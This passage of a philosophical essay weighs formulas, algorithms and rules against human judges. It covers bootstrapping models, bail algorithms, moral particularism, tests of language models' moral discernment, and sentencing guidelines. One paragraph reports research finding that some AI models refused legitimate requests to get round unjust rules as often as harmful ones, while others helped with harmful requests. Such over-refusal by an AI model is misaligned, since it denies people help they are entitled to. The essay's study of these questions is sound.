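| R<sub>s</sub>: how well a weighted sum of the scores reproduces the ratings | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| R<sub>e</sub>: how well the best weighted sum reproduces the diagnoses | 0.46 | 0.46 |
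| G: correlation between those two weighted sums | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| C: correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Accuracy of the ratings | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy of the model | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The parts combine as follows:

accuracy of the judge = G × R<sub>e</sub> × R<sub>s</sub> + C × √(1 − R<sub>e</sub>²) × √(1 − R<sub>s</sub>²)

accuracy of the model = G × R<sub>e</sub>

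The model gains because R<sub>s</sub>, which is below 1 for any real judge, drops out. It loses the term with C, which stands for any insight that a weighted sum can't express. For the typical psychologist, the gain was about 0.07 and the loss about 0.05. The net improvement was small, but 25 of the 29 models beat the psychologist they copied. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% still beat their psychologist.

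The model of the composite was slightly less accurate than the composite itself. Averaging the experts' ratings had already removed most of the individual scatter, so the model had less noise to remove and could discard more of the experts' insight. The composite was also more accurate than the typical model of a single expert. When 29 experts have time to rate every case, averaging their ratings improves accuracy more than replacing one of them with a formula.

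R<sub>s</sub> differs from repeat stability. A psychologist who always applied the same complicated rule would have perfect repeat stability, but a weighted sum might reproduce her ratings poorly, giving her a low R<sub>s</sub>. A linear model of her would discard the parts of her rule that a weighted sum can't express, just as it discards other judges' inconsistency. This loss did little harm in Goldberg's data and none in an experiment he cites. One participant in that experiment learned to judge 180 combinations of size, shape and colour according to a pattern that no weighted sum could fully capture. His judgments correlated with the right answers at 0.84, and those of a linear model of him at 0.89.

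Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies of this kind and found that the models did better than the judges overall, though results varied widely. A model of 43 bank loan officers was 0.03 better than the officers at forecasting bankruptcy, while a model of 40 family doctors was 0.05 worse than the doctors at matching an expert guideline on antidepressants.

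Part of the models' success may have little to do with the experts they copy. Robyn Dawes and others showed that equal weights, or even random ones, do remarkably well as long as each fact counts in the right direction. If favourable facts tend to occur together, most sets of weights put people in roughly the same order. Grove and Meehl found in their review that fitted weights still have some advantage, but much of the models' success comes from choosing which facts to count and in which direction. That choice is fairly easy for parole or grades, but in ethics it is often what people disagree about.

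### Why averages favour the formula

Recht argues that the formula's success is less surprising than it looks. Meehl compared experts and formulas on questions with a few possible outcomes and facts that a machine can read, and he scored both by their average success. Recht shows that the best possible predictions under those conditions are always statistical.

Suppose the benefits office wants to forecast which claimants will repay a debt. A hundred claimants have identical files, and 70 of them later repay. The penalty for each forecast is the squared gap between the stated chance of repayment and the outcome, counting repayment as 1 and default as 0. A forecaster who sees only the files can't tell the claimants apart and does best by giving each a 70% chance, for an average penalty of 0.21. An official who says 50% on some days and 90% on others, depending only on her mood, averages 0.25.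 The extra 0.04 is the square of her 20-point scatter, which adds to the penalty just as squared noise adds to squared bias.

Recht calls this "metrical determinism", because the choice of measure settles which method is best. His proof concerns the best rule for a given set of facts. It doesn't guarantee that an actual formula comes close to that rule, or that it would beat a person who knows more facts, so the studies of counsellors and psychiatrists still add evidence about how formulas compare with people in practice. Recht also warns that formulas become less accurate as populations change, and that people who defer to them too often may lose their own skill. Good average accuracy also does little for the person whose case the formula gets wrong.

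### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known exception. A sociologist has an equation that gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday. She then learns that he broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to stick with 84%. A formula is unlikely to include a fact this rare, but there are many kinds of rare fact, and together they may affect a fair number of cases.

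Experts who override a formula often appeal to the example of the broken leg, in which a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema but the expert knows he has just broken his leg. Grove and Meehl reply that expert and formula are equally accurate when they agree, so if experts were usually right when they disagreed with the formula, they would be more accurate overall. The studies show that they are not. A broken leg is unusual because anyone can see the cast and everyone knows what it prevents. A parole board that senses a change of heart cannot be sure that the change is real or that it will keep the prisoner out of trouble.

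This arithmetic counts all disagreements together, as Grove and Meehl admit. An expert may depart from a formula because she has noticed something it leaves out, such as a broken leg, or only because she weighed the usual facts differently that day. Errors from the second kind of departure could hide gains from the first. In 1996, Grove and Meehl knew of no study that separated the two kinds.

Later research on bail comes closer to moral judgment. American bail judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail, and in the places studied the law tells them to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, simulated replacing the judges with an algorithm. They estimated that it could cut crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or cut the jail population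 by 42.0% without more crime. "Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court. *Man and machine* adds that, as in Goldberg's study, a model trained to predict the judges' own decisions did better than the judges.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who could override an algorithm's release recommendations. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge would not count as less accurate merely for being more lenient. They could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, but they could estimate it because cases reached the judges more or less at random.

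Overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. Angelova and her colleagues also modelled the judges' decisions using the facts the algorithm had. The weaker judges did worse than their model and the stronger ones did better, so the stronger judges evidently made good use of facts outside the algorithm's data. In a survey, the stronger judges put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants just after hearing about someone else's arrest for a violent offence.

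A ban on overrides would therefore prevent the harm most judges do when they override the formula, but it would also waste the skill of some judges. The court could in principle give discretion only to judges who use it well, but it would need records of outcomes to identify them.

The evidence on bail doesn't all favour algorithms. *Man and machine* reports that in the first randomised trial, judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time and made no fewer errors than judges who never saw them. One analysis found that the recommendations were wrong more often than judges deciding alone. Judges can also override recommendations inconsistently. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites a study of Kentucky, where judges ignored advice to be lenient more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024)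 found that judges facing re-election followed advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, then returned to their earlier behaviour, while misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

Some departures from a formula are based on a relevant fact that the formula lacks. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* fitted small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions, to the bail decisions of 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of decisions didn't fit any good tree. The researchers read the records for a sample of these, and every one involved an error in the data, charges from outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the database lacked. Nobody checked whether the magistrates' decisions turned out well. But where the data were wrong, a formula would have applied its weights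 consistently to false facts.

### A formula for moral verdicts

For a moral question such as Joseph's debt, we have no record of right answers to fit a formula to or to check an official against. But we can build a model of the official from past files and verdicts alone, and Goldberg designed his method for this situation.

But he could only show that it worked on a question with known answers, and he assumed that the result would carry over. It may not, because Kaufmann and Wittmann found that models of judges gained more when the standard was an objective outcome than when it was someone's opinion or a test score. The lens model also contains quantities that nobody can measure in ethics. If the right verdict depends on combinations of facts that a weighted sum misses, and a good judge sees them, C may be large enough for the model of the judge to do worse than the judge.

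The kidney surveys show what such a model looks like. Boerstler and colleagues assumed that each participant attaches a weight to each fact about a patient, and that the difference between two patients' totals gives the odds of choosing one over the other:

log(chance of A ÷ chance of B) = A's total − B's total.

Suppose one participant, Nadia, gives 0.1 points for each year of life gained, 0.4 for each elderly dependant and 0.2 for each year of waiting. Patient A would gain 10 years, has one elderly dependant and has waited five years, for a total of 2.4. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependants and has waited three years, for a total of 2.6. Because the totals differ by only 0.2, Nadia picks B about 55% of the time. A program that always picks the higher total picks B every time. More flexible models that Boerstler and his colleagues fitted to each person's choices were about 90%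 accurate on average, but the weights are hard to estimate because people's answers are unstable in close cases, which provide the most information about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

Suppose Nadia also takes off half a point for each step up in obesity, out of distaste and for no medical reason. If two patients differ only by one such step, she picks the slimmer one about 62% of the time. The program picks the slimmer one every time, so the heavier patient loses the 38% chance that Nadia's inconsistency had left. If a program copied a judge's prison terms instead, the bias would stay the same size, because a linear formula fitted in the usual way has the same average as the verdicts it copies. Goldberg quotes an early warning from Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that a model built from several judges will keep any misconception they share.

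The formula at least makes the bias visible. Nadia can see the half point for obesity among her weights and remove it. But she has to decide for herself that it doesn't belong there, because she can't tell from her past choices alone whether a weight reflects a prejudice or a principle.

Outcomes can sometimes reveal bias in past decisions. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, argues that a program can shed the bias in the human decisions it learns from if those decisions were noisy enough. If a biased hiring manager occasionally hires someone she would normally reject, the program can learn from how well that person does the job. A program can't learn this way from Nadia's occasional decisions to give the kidney to the heavier patient, because nothing that happens afterwards will show whether those decisions were right.

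A weighted sum may also misrepresent how people think. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the public about kidney allocation. Half used thresholds or otherwise gave a fact weight that didn't rise steadily with its size. Someone might, for example, care whether a patient has any dependants but not how many. Six were unsure of some of their judgments, and four changed their minds as they talked. The researchers want models that capture people's considered rules and leave out slips in applying them. A program given only people's choices can easily treat a considered exception as a slip. Thirteen interviewees thought AI might be useful here, but 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight.

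A hospital would also have to decide whose weights to use. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, proposed a program that learns how weights vary across many people and draws a set at random from that distribution when it matches donors with patients. This reflects the range of opinion better than one fixed set would, but two patients in identical positions could get different priorities on different days because the program had drawn different weights.

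## The particularist objection

The formula that copied Nadia's choices gave each fact about a patient the same weight in every case. Particularists deny that moral reasons work like this. In their view, sound moral judgment doesn't depend on true general principles. If they are right, a program could apply its formula with perfect consistency and still treat morally different cases as alike.

The best-known particularist is the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy, whose *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) is the fullest defence of the view.

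- A fact that is a reason for something in one case can be no reason for it in another, or even a reason against it. Dancy calls this holism about reasons.
- Moral reasons are no different from other reasons in this respect.
- A moral principle needs a fact that makes the same difference wherever it occurs.

Particularists conclude that moral thought doesn't depend on principles. People can have moral reasons, and judge well by them, even if no fact counts the same way in every case.

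Dancy's *Moral Particularism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates holism with an example from outside ethics. If something looks red to you, you normally have a reason to believe that it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe that the thing is blue. The usual reason has disappeared, rather than being outweighed by a stronger one. Dancy presumes that moral reasons work the same way, partly because nobody can say with confidence which reasons are the moral ones, and it would be strange if reasons that are so hard to tell apart from others followed a different logic.

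The premise about principles covers both absolute and contributory principles. Under an absolute principle, every act of a certain type, such as breaking a promise, is wrong. Under a contributory principle, the fact that an act breaks a promise only counts against it, and other considerations can outweigh that fact. W. D. Ross built a moral theory on contributory principles in 1930 and held that a promise is always some reason to do what one promised. Dancy asks what Ross would say about someone who has promised not to keep her next three promises.

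Dancy allows that some facts may always count the same way, but he denies that morality depends on them. In Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Garrett Cullity discusses a weaker particularism, on which some facts count for an action in some cases and against it in others, while other facts always count the same way. He points out that its defenders can't base their argument on holism about all reasons.

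### One fact, several roles

Dancy explains how a reason can vanish or reverse by separating the facts that count for or against an act from the facts that affect whether, and how strongly, those first facts count. The table applies his terms to Joseph, who spent his $2,400 overpayment on rent and food.

| Role | What a fact in this role does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Favourer | Counts for a verdict | Joseph spent the money on rent and food |
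| Enabler | Allows another fact to count | He did not know about the error |
| Disabler | Stops another fact from counting | He had read a letter warning him that the payment was wrong |
| Intensifier | Makes a reason stronger | His landlord was about to evict him |
| Attenuator | Makes a reason weaker | His sister had offered to pay the rent |

Enablers are easy to mistake for reasons. Suppose another claimant knew as little about the error as Joseph did but still has the whole $2,400 in the bank. This claimant's ignorance alone gives the office no reason to let him keep the money. In Dancy's own example, a promise is a reason to act only if nobody forced the person to make it, but the absence of force is not a further reason to act.

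A fact can also count in someone's favour in one case and against them in another, as a prompt report of the overpayment might. If the office wrote back that the payment was correct, the report counts in Joseph's favour, because he checked before spending the money. If the office never replied and he spent the money anyway, an official might hold the report against him.

A weighted sum can't represent these relations. Let S be 1 if a claimant spent the money on necessities and 0 if she didn't, and let N be 1 if she did not know about the error and 0 if she did. Suppose the spending is worth 3 points towards a waiver, but only for someone who did not know. Spending alone is then worth nothing, ignorance alone is worth nothing, and the two together are worth 3. No pair of fixed weights gives that result, but multiplication does:

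strength of the reason = 3 × N × S.

A program can multiply as easily as it can add, so holism rules out only the simplest formulas.

### Putting the exceptions into the rule

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge make the same point about principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives their example from Kant, who arguably thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an act only when both the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with the moral law. The moral significance of happiness then varies, as holism requires, but a principle determines when it counts. The American test for waiving an overpayment has a similar structure, because the other grounds for a waiver count only if the claimant was not at fault.

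Dancy replied that if holism is true, any such principles would be "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge answered that this depends on what goodness is. If being good were the same as being a pleasure without malice, pleasure would count in some cases and not in others, but the principle would not be an accident.

Dancy also doubts that the list of exceptions ever ends. A promise is a reason to act unless the promised act is immoral, or someone extracted the promise by force, and so on with no obvious stopping point. He adds that even a complete list would only guarantee that the case contained a reason, and would not itself be one. That matters to a philosopher who wants to explain why Joseph deserves a waiver. The guarantee would be enough for a program, which only has to produce the right verdict, but the list would have to be finite and somebody would have to know it.

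McKeever and Ridge argue that a wise person can judge well in a wide range of new situations because she has absorbed "a finite and manageable set" of principles that cover all of morality. Leibowitz quotes this claim in *Explaining Moral Knowledge* (2014) and replies that particularists don't need it to explain how someone knows that an act is right. He sees wisdom as a skill that applies widely but can fail in completely unfamiliar circumstances.

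Richard Holton proposed a compromise in which each principle contains the words "that's it". If an act is a lie, and that's it, the act is wrong. "That's it" means that, given the facts, no other principle overrides this one. A program can confirm that no listed exception applies, but not that the list is complete. Meehl's equation for predicting whether a man would go to the cinema failed because a broken leg was not among its listed exceptions.

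### Seeing what a case calls for

John McDowell's "Virtue and Reason" (1979) gives a deeper reason to doubt that anyone could write the full list. He held that people who know what to do know it through a distinctive way of seeing situations, which comes from their character, and not by applying universal principles. He drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil told to keep adding 2. After 1,000 the pupil writes 1,004 and 1,008, and he insists that he is going on as before. The teacher can give him a further rule, but he may misapply that one too. At some point he has to see, without another rule, what counts as going on in the same way. Likewise, an official with a rule to excuse claimants who acted "reasonably" still has to recognise reasonable conduct in a case unlike any she has met.

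McKeever and Ridge reply that fluent speakers just "see" that a sentence is ungrammatical, even though grammar may well have rules. The example of the pupil also proves less about machines than it might seem to, because it applies to arithmetic as much as to ethics, and computers add 2 without difficulty.

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that moral verdicts must follow some pattern. They describe a verdict that changes as we learn more facts. We judge an act wrong when we learn that it broke a promise, right when we learn that it saved a life, and wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result. People learn the word "wrong" from a limited number of such cases, yet they can apply it to new ones. According to the argument, they could not do this if wrong acts had nothing in common that we could describe in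 non-moral terms.

Dancy compares moral competence to knowing the word "and". Speakers understand "two and two make four" and "John and Mary lifted the boulder" without working from a single core meaning. In the same way, an experienced judge knows the range of differences that cruelty can make, and this helps her recognise a new one. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could answer that a range of uses is still a pattern, though a complicated one. Some particularists follow McDowell and call moral terms "shapeless", meaning that wrong acts have nothing in common except that they are wrong. In *Shapelessness and predication*, Tsu defends this claim and finds no compelling argument against it from Jackson, Pettit and Smith.

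Most people on both sides accept that cases which match in every non-moral respect deserve the same verdict. If so, a table of every possible case and its verdict would be a true generalisation. They don't call it a principle, because most of its details would be irrelevant and it would explain nothing.

### Whether anyone could trust a particularist

Brad Hooker objects to particularism on practical grounds. Cooperation depends on predicting what others will do, and he thinks principles make people's actions easier to predict. Suppose an official promises Joseph that she won't collect anything before spring. He can plan around that promise with more confidence if she believes that a promise always gives her a reason to keep it than if she believes that this one might turn out to give her none.

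Dancy replied that people can judge case by case and still be predictable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we need evidence to tell whether such people are more or less predictable than people who apply principles. In the experiments on sacrificial dilemmas, about a quarter of people's verdicts changed within a week or so. Some of those people may have been trying to apply principles, so the result doesn't prove that particularists would do worse, but it does weaken Dancy's claim.

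Principles may also stop people from making exceptions in their own favour. To resist that temptation, Dancy would have people look again, as hard as they can, at the reasons in the case. He admits that this can fail, but says the same of principles. He worries more about the person who refuses to make a decision that is obviously right on the facts because he can't reconcile it with an earlier one. An official who turned Joseph down only because she had wrongly turned down someone else last week would be making that mistake.

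### What remains of the case for a machine

Particularism doesn't excuse an official who refuses Joseph because it is late on a Friday. Dancy writes that everyone agrees there must be some relevant difference between two cases that get different verdicts. Particularists can therefore accept premise 1 (that a reliable moral judge treats like cases alike), and they too count noise as a fault. Their objection doesn't apply to noise audits, because every judge in an audit sees the same file.

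The particularist objection does affect comparisons between different files. The fairness condition that Dwork and her colleagues proposed needs a measure of how different two claimants are. The simplest measure adds a fixed amount for each difference, such as an illness or a prompt report. If holism is true, no fixed amount is right for a prompt report. A machine that matched claimants by ticking five boxes on a form would consistently treat some unlike cases alike.

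Joseph will also want to know why his case came out differently from Marta's. A generalist, who thinks moral judgment depends on principles, might demand a principle that separates the two cases. Dancy suggests that a particularist might ask only for some reason for the difference, and he notes that some people wouldn't ask even for that, provided a relevant difference exists. That last standard is too weak for a public office. An official who can't name any difference may have noticed something subtle or may just be tired, and neither Joseph nor her supervisor could tell which.

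### Systems that learn from examples

A language model learns from enormous amounts of text rather than working from a short list of features, and any detail of a story can in principle change how it treats any other detail. In this respect it resembles Dancy's experienced judge more than a points table does. Benedict Smith (2006), in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, notes that Dancy allows that people can build a general competence from particular cases, with principles serving only as "reminders" of the importance a fact can have.

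A trained model is still a finite formula, though a very long one. If it judged new cases as well as a wise person does, Jackson, Pettit and Smith could say that it had found their pattern. A particularist could reply that its billions of numbers are more like the gigantic table than like a principle, because they don't explain why anything is wrong. The argument for a consistent machine depends on whether the machine can identify what matters in a case and how the facts affect one another, not on how that dispute is settled.

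Most tests of models reveal little about whether a model can pick out the important facts for itself. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations of models' moral competence. Almost all used scenarios whose writer had already selected those facts, and only one gave the model a raw stream of information. Twenty-eight of the evaluations measured consistency, but only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information.

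*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, International Association for Safe and Ethical AI conference, 2026) tested more directly whether models notice moral detail. In the first of two experiments, six language models and members of the public responded to twelve scenarios from published research. They listed the morally relevant features, weighed them, explained why each mattered, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks, and four models did better at picking out the relevant features.

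The second experiment used twelve new stories that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words. This time three of the six models did worse than the public at picking out what mattered. The estimates imply that assessors would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list to the public's about 41% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Flash's 45% and DeepSeek's 47%. The other three models and professional philosophers did about as well as the public, and the philosophers had no significant advantage on any task.

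The comparison somewhat favored the humans, because Kilov and colleagues used the best of several human answers to each story but the first answer from each model. The assessors may also have reacted to style. And the older scenarios could have been in the models' training data, so the buried details may not fully explain why the models did worse on the new ones.

Those models are now well out of date. In a later essay, *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar, who worked on both papers, describes a larger test. His group took 1,000 cases and added irrelevant details, a surrounding chat or material meant to distract. Newer models picked out much the same features as they had without the additions. Lazar concludes that models are now better than people, including philosophers, at finding the morally relevant features of written cases. However, the distraction test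 compares a model's list of features with its own earlier list, so it measures invariance, and a model that missed the same fact both times would pass. Lazar also says that anyone who has boiled a real situation down to under 500 words has already done almost all the noticing. For instance, someone has to record Joseph's obvious confusion at the counter in the file before any model can take it into account.

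A model also has to recognise how one fact can change the moral significance of another. A rule against something is normally a reason not to help a person do it, but the rule's absurdity or injustice may disable that reason. Lazar and two colleagues tested whether models recognise such disablers. OpenAI's GPT models refused to help people get round bad rules about as often as they refused requests that deserved refusal. Grok models made the opposite mistake and helped with many harmful requests, while Claude and Gemini models distinguished the cases better. Lazar thinks the models are capable of telling the difference, and blames the way companies train them.

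### Moral truths that may not fit together

*Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) raises a problem that better noticing would not solve. It starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that true things are connected in a web and lies don't fit into it. In geography, for example, if Paris is west of Prague, then Prague is east of Paris. A model that has learned one of these facts can in principle infer the other, and it can reject a false claim because it conflicts with everything else it has learned.

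Queloz doubts that ethics forms such a web. He draws on value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, who held that there are many distinct values, that some inherently conflict, and that no common scale or fixed ranking settles every conflict. Two contradictory beliefs about geography can't both be true, but honesty and kindness can both matter even when they conflict, and someone who lies to be kind can rightly regret the lie. So a developer who filtered conflicting values out of a model's training data to make it consistent would give the model a less accurate picture of morality.

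He infers that models will have more difficulty repairing gaps and errors in what they have learned about ethics than about geography. He also argues that when values conflict, the person who has to act must judge for herself which matters more in that situation. An AI model called Kaleido can list the values that bear on a choice and score the relevance of each. But GPT-4 generated its training data, so the score roughly reflects how likely GPT-4 would be to mention a value, not how important that value is to the person choosing.

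Queloz's argument depends on pluralism, which utilitarians usually reject because they measure everything by a single value. Even if pluralism is true, it threatens coherence between verdicts on different cases more than it threatens equal treatment of like ones. Honesty can count for an act and kindness against it, but the office still can't both waive and collect the same debt. The point about personal judgment also suits private choices better than official ones. An official deciding about Joseph's $2,400 isn't choosing how to live her own life, as is the person in one of Queloz's examples who chooses between careers in philosophy and consulting.

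### Reasonable inconsistency

In *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues apply similar doubts to the testing of language models. They distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that, under each of them, inconsistency can sometimes be justified and desirable. They would keep consistency as a defeasible norm, which a model could depart from for a recognisable moral or contextual reason, provided that the reason was transparent. In their view, benchmarks that treat consistency as good without qualification are misguided and may do harm.

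A model that waives Joseph's debt but collects from someone with a similar file doesn't violate premise 1 if it has found a relevant difference. It is inconsistent in the stricter sense only when the cases really are alike, for example when it corrects an earlier mistake. Requiring a transparent reason helps to distinguish both situations from noise. If an official can't name any difference, Joseph can't make that distinction.

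A stated reason still needs checking because, as Lazar observes, current models can easily produce a justification for any side of a question. A tester can remove the fact that the model cites and ask again. If the model cites Joseph's prompt report as its reason for refusing him, but still refuses him when the file contains no report, the report didn't decide his case.

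## Rules versus standards: uniform treatment against fit to the case

An office that doesn't trust its officials to spot the relevant differences between cases can decide in advance which differences will count. A highway department does this when it posts a 70-mile-an-hour speed limit. The limit is a rule because lawmakers fix its content before any case arises. "Drive reasonably" is a standard because a police officer or a judge settles its content when applying it to a particular driver.

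In the 1990s, Montana replaced its daytime speed limit, a rule, with a standard that required only a reasonable speed. According to Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*, the change led to a lot of litigation, and the Montana Supreme Court struck the law down because it gave drivers too little notice of their obligations. The driver in that case, Rudy Stanko, had been driving 85 miles per hour. The patrolman who ticketed him testified that 85 was too fast but gave no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable.

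Under a standard such as "drive at a reasonable speed", a patrolman can consider the fog, the traffic and the state of the tyres, but two patrolmen can disagree about the same driver. A speed limit largely prevents that disagreement, though only by ignoring those conditions.

### No dogs allowed

In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer uses a restaurant to show how a rule can fail to fit its purpose. A customer's dog runs about barking, so the restaurant's owner puts up a sign that says "No dogs allowed" to protect diners from annoyance. The rule is over-inclusive because it keeps out a guide dog that would sleep under the table, and under-inclusive because it lets in a man who shouts into his phone. Both errors occur because the owner picked out one fact, being a dog, that often but not always goes with annoyance.

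The Social Security Administration's $1,000 limit for waiving debts without further inquiry has the same two faults. A rich claimant who owes $900 gets the waiver, while a nearly destitute one who owes $1,100 has to argue for it.

If the restaurant owner admitted every dog that plainly bothered nobody, he would be deciding by the standard "no annoying customers", and the sign would make no difference. Schauer concludes that a norm works as a rule only if people follow it even in some cases where its purpose favors the opposite decision. Any effective rule will therefore fit some cases badly. He did not think this made rules foolish, and in *Formalism* (1988) he had already urged lawyers to rethink their aversion to deciding cases by the letter of a rule.

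His analysis raises a problem for anyone who defends rules on the basis of premise 1, that a reliable moral judge treats like cases alike. A perfect judge with no rules would treat like cases alike and unlike cases differently, whereas a rule makes her treat the guide dog like Angus. The case for rules therefore depends on judges being imperfect. The sign stops a spiteful waiter from turning away customers he dislikes on the pretext that their dogs are a nuisance, but it also stops a sensible waiter from letting in the guide dog.

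### When a rule is worth writing

Louis Kaplow's "Rules Versus Standards: An Economic Analysis" (1992) treats the choice as a matter of cost. Rules cost more to write, because someone has to work out in advance what the law should require in each kind of case. Standards cost more to apply, because officials have to work it out each time, and people who want to obey the law may have to pay for advice. So a rule is worth writing when similar cases come up often.

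Suppose a rule on overpayments would cost $200,000 to write and $50 per request to apply, while a standard would cost $20,000 to write and $500 per request. For n requests,

cost of the rule = $200,000 + $50n

cost of the standard = $20,000 + $500n.

The rule and the standard cost the same at 400 requests. In the two years that the agency's inspector general studied, the average office handled about 211, so an office writing its own law would spend less with a standard. Together the offices handled about 176,000. For that many requests, the rule costs about $9 million and the standard about $88 million.

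These sums leave out the cost of wrong decisions. Each one can be counted as a loss of $2,400, the size of Joseph's debt. If the rule gives the wrong answer in 10% of cases and officials applying the standard do so in 5%, the cost per request rises to $290 for the rule and $620 for the standard, and the break-even point moves to about 545 requests. If the cases vary so much that the rule is wrong in 30% of them, it costs $770 per request, and the standard is cheaper however many requests arrive.

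Kaplow adds that standards can also fit cases badly. A rule can have dozens of exceptions, as tax codes do, while a hurried official can apply a standard by looking at only one or two facts. How well a norm fits depends largely on how many facts it takes into account, and rule-makers leave facts out mainly because each one costs money to study, write down and check. A machine that did this work cheaply would weaken the usual argument against rules, that they fit individual cases badly.

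### Sentencing by table

The United States tried to make criminal sentences uniform on a large scale. In 1973 Marvin Frankel, a federal judge in New York, published *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order*. At the time a federal judge could give an armed bank robber anything from probation to 25 years, and appeal courts rarely interfered. Frankel called such power "terrifying and intolerable" in a country that professed to live by the rule of law. He wanted a commission to write binding rules and a checklist for scoring the relevant facts numerically where possible. He also thought computers might help judges think in an orderly way.

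Congress took up much of his plan in the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which created the commission and abolished federal parole. The commission's guidelines, which took effect in November 1987, centred on a table with 43 rows for the seriousness of the offence and six columns for the offender's record. In the 1990s, for example, robbery started at row 20. The judge added two rows if the target was a bank and subtracted two if the robber accepted responsibility, so a first offender who robbed a bank and accepted responsibility faced a range of 33 to 41 months in prison. The judge could go outside the range only for something the commission had not adequately considered.

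James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith measured the effect in 1999 by comparing judges who had received similar mixes of cases. In 1986 and 1987, the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. From 1988 to 1993, they differed by about 11%, or 3.9 months. The gap shrank by a third as a percentage but only by a fifth in months, because sentences had become longer.

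Even that may overstate the gain. The study compared the sentences that judges announced, but before 1987 parole boards evened out some of the differences in time actually served. The study also measured only level noise, so it would have missed any remaining pattern noise.

The guidelines shifted some discretion from judges to prosecutors. They fixed how to turn facts into a sentence, but prosecutors chose the charges and could agree with the defence on which facts to put before the court. If two couriers carry the same amount of a drug, one prosecutor may charge the whole amount while another accepts a guilty plea to part of it. A judge who applies the guidelines correctly will then give the couriers different sentences. Stith and the judge José Cabranes made this criticism in *Fear of Judging* (1998). Comparing judges can't reveal this disparity, because when courts assign cases at random,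 every judge gets a similar mix of lenient and strict prosecutors.

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the binding guidelines violated the right to trial by jury, because they required judges to lengthen sentences based on facts that no jury had found. The court therefore made the guidelines advisory. The legal scholar Crystal Yang later analysed about 400,000 sentences from before and after the change. A defendant whose judge was one standard deviation harsher than average received 2.8 extra months before *Booker* and 5.9 afterwards. Together with the earlier study, this is good evidence that binding guidelines had reduced disagreement between judges.

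Neither study can show that the uniform sentences were better ones. The guidelines' drug tables treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder, a ratio that the commission came to regard as unjustified. While the guidelines were binding, judges had to apply that ratio to everyone. After *Booker* they could reject it, and in 2007 the Supreme Court confirmed that they could do so simply because they disagreed with it. This discretion let sentences vary more from judge to judge, but it also let judges correct an error in the tables.

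### A speed limit for every driver

In "The Death of Rules and Standards" (2017), the law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett argue that lawmakers will eventually not have to choose between the two. The legislature would state only a goal, such as the right balance between road deaths and travel time. A program would use accident data to predict which speed best serves that goal for a particular road, driver and weather conditions. The driver would see "61" on her dashboard, an instruction Casey and Niblett call a micro-directive. She would know exactly what the law required before she acted, as with a rule, and the requirement would fit her situation, as with a good standard. In Kaplow's terms, writing a separate rule for every case would cost almost nothing.

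Law & Liberty's essay describes an app that predicts which speed a court would call reasonable, rather than which speed is safe. If courts disagree widely about similar drivers, the app can report the average of their views, but it can't determine whether that average is right.

Driving suits the proposal because lawmakers can count deaths and minutes, though Casey and Niblett still leave the legislature to decide how many minutes of other people's time a life is worth. Joseph's debt is harder. A program might predict whether he will miss his rent if the office collects, or what most officials would decide, but neither prediction determines how much his hardship should weigh against the public's money. A legislature that settled that question exactly enough for a program to apply would already have made most of the decisions that the standard "against equity and good conscience" was meant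 to leave for later.

Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, state a general version of this objection, which they call the "law of conservation of judgment". In their view, a court that hands a constitutional question to a language model still relies on value judgments, which come either from the person who writes the prompt or from the model's training and design, perhaps without the judge noticing. The decision to use the model is also a value judgment.

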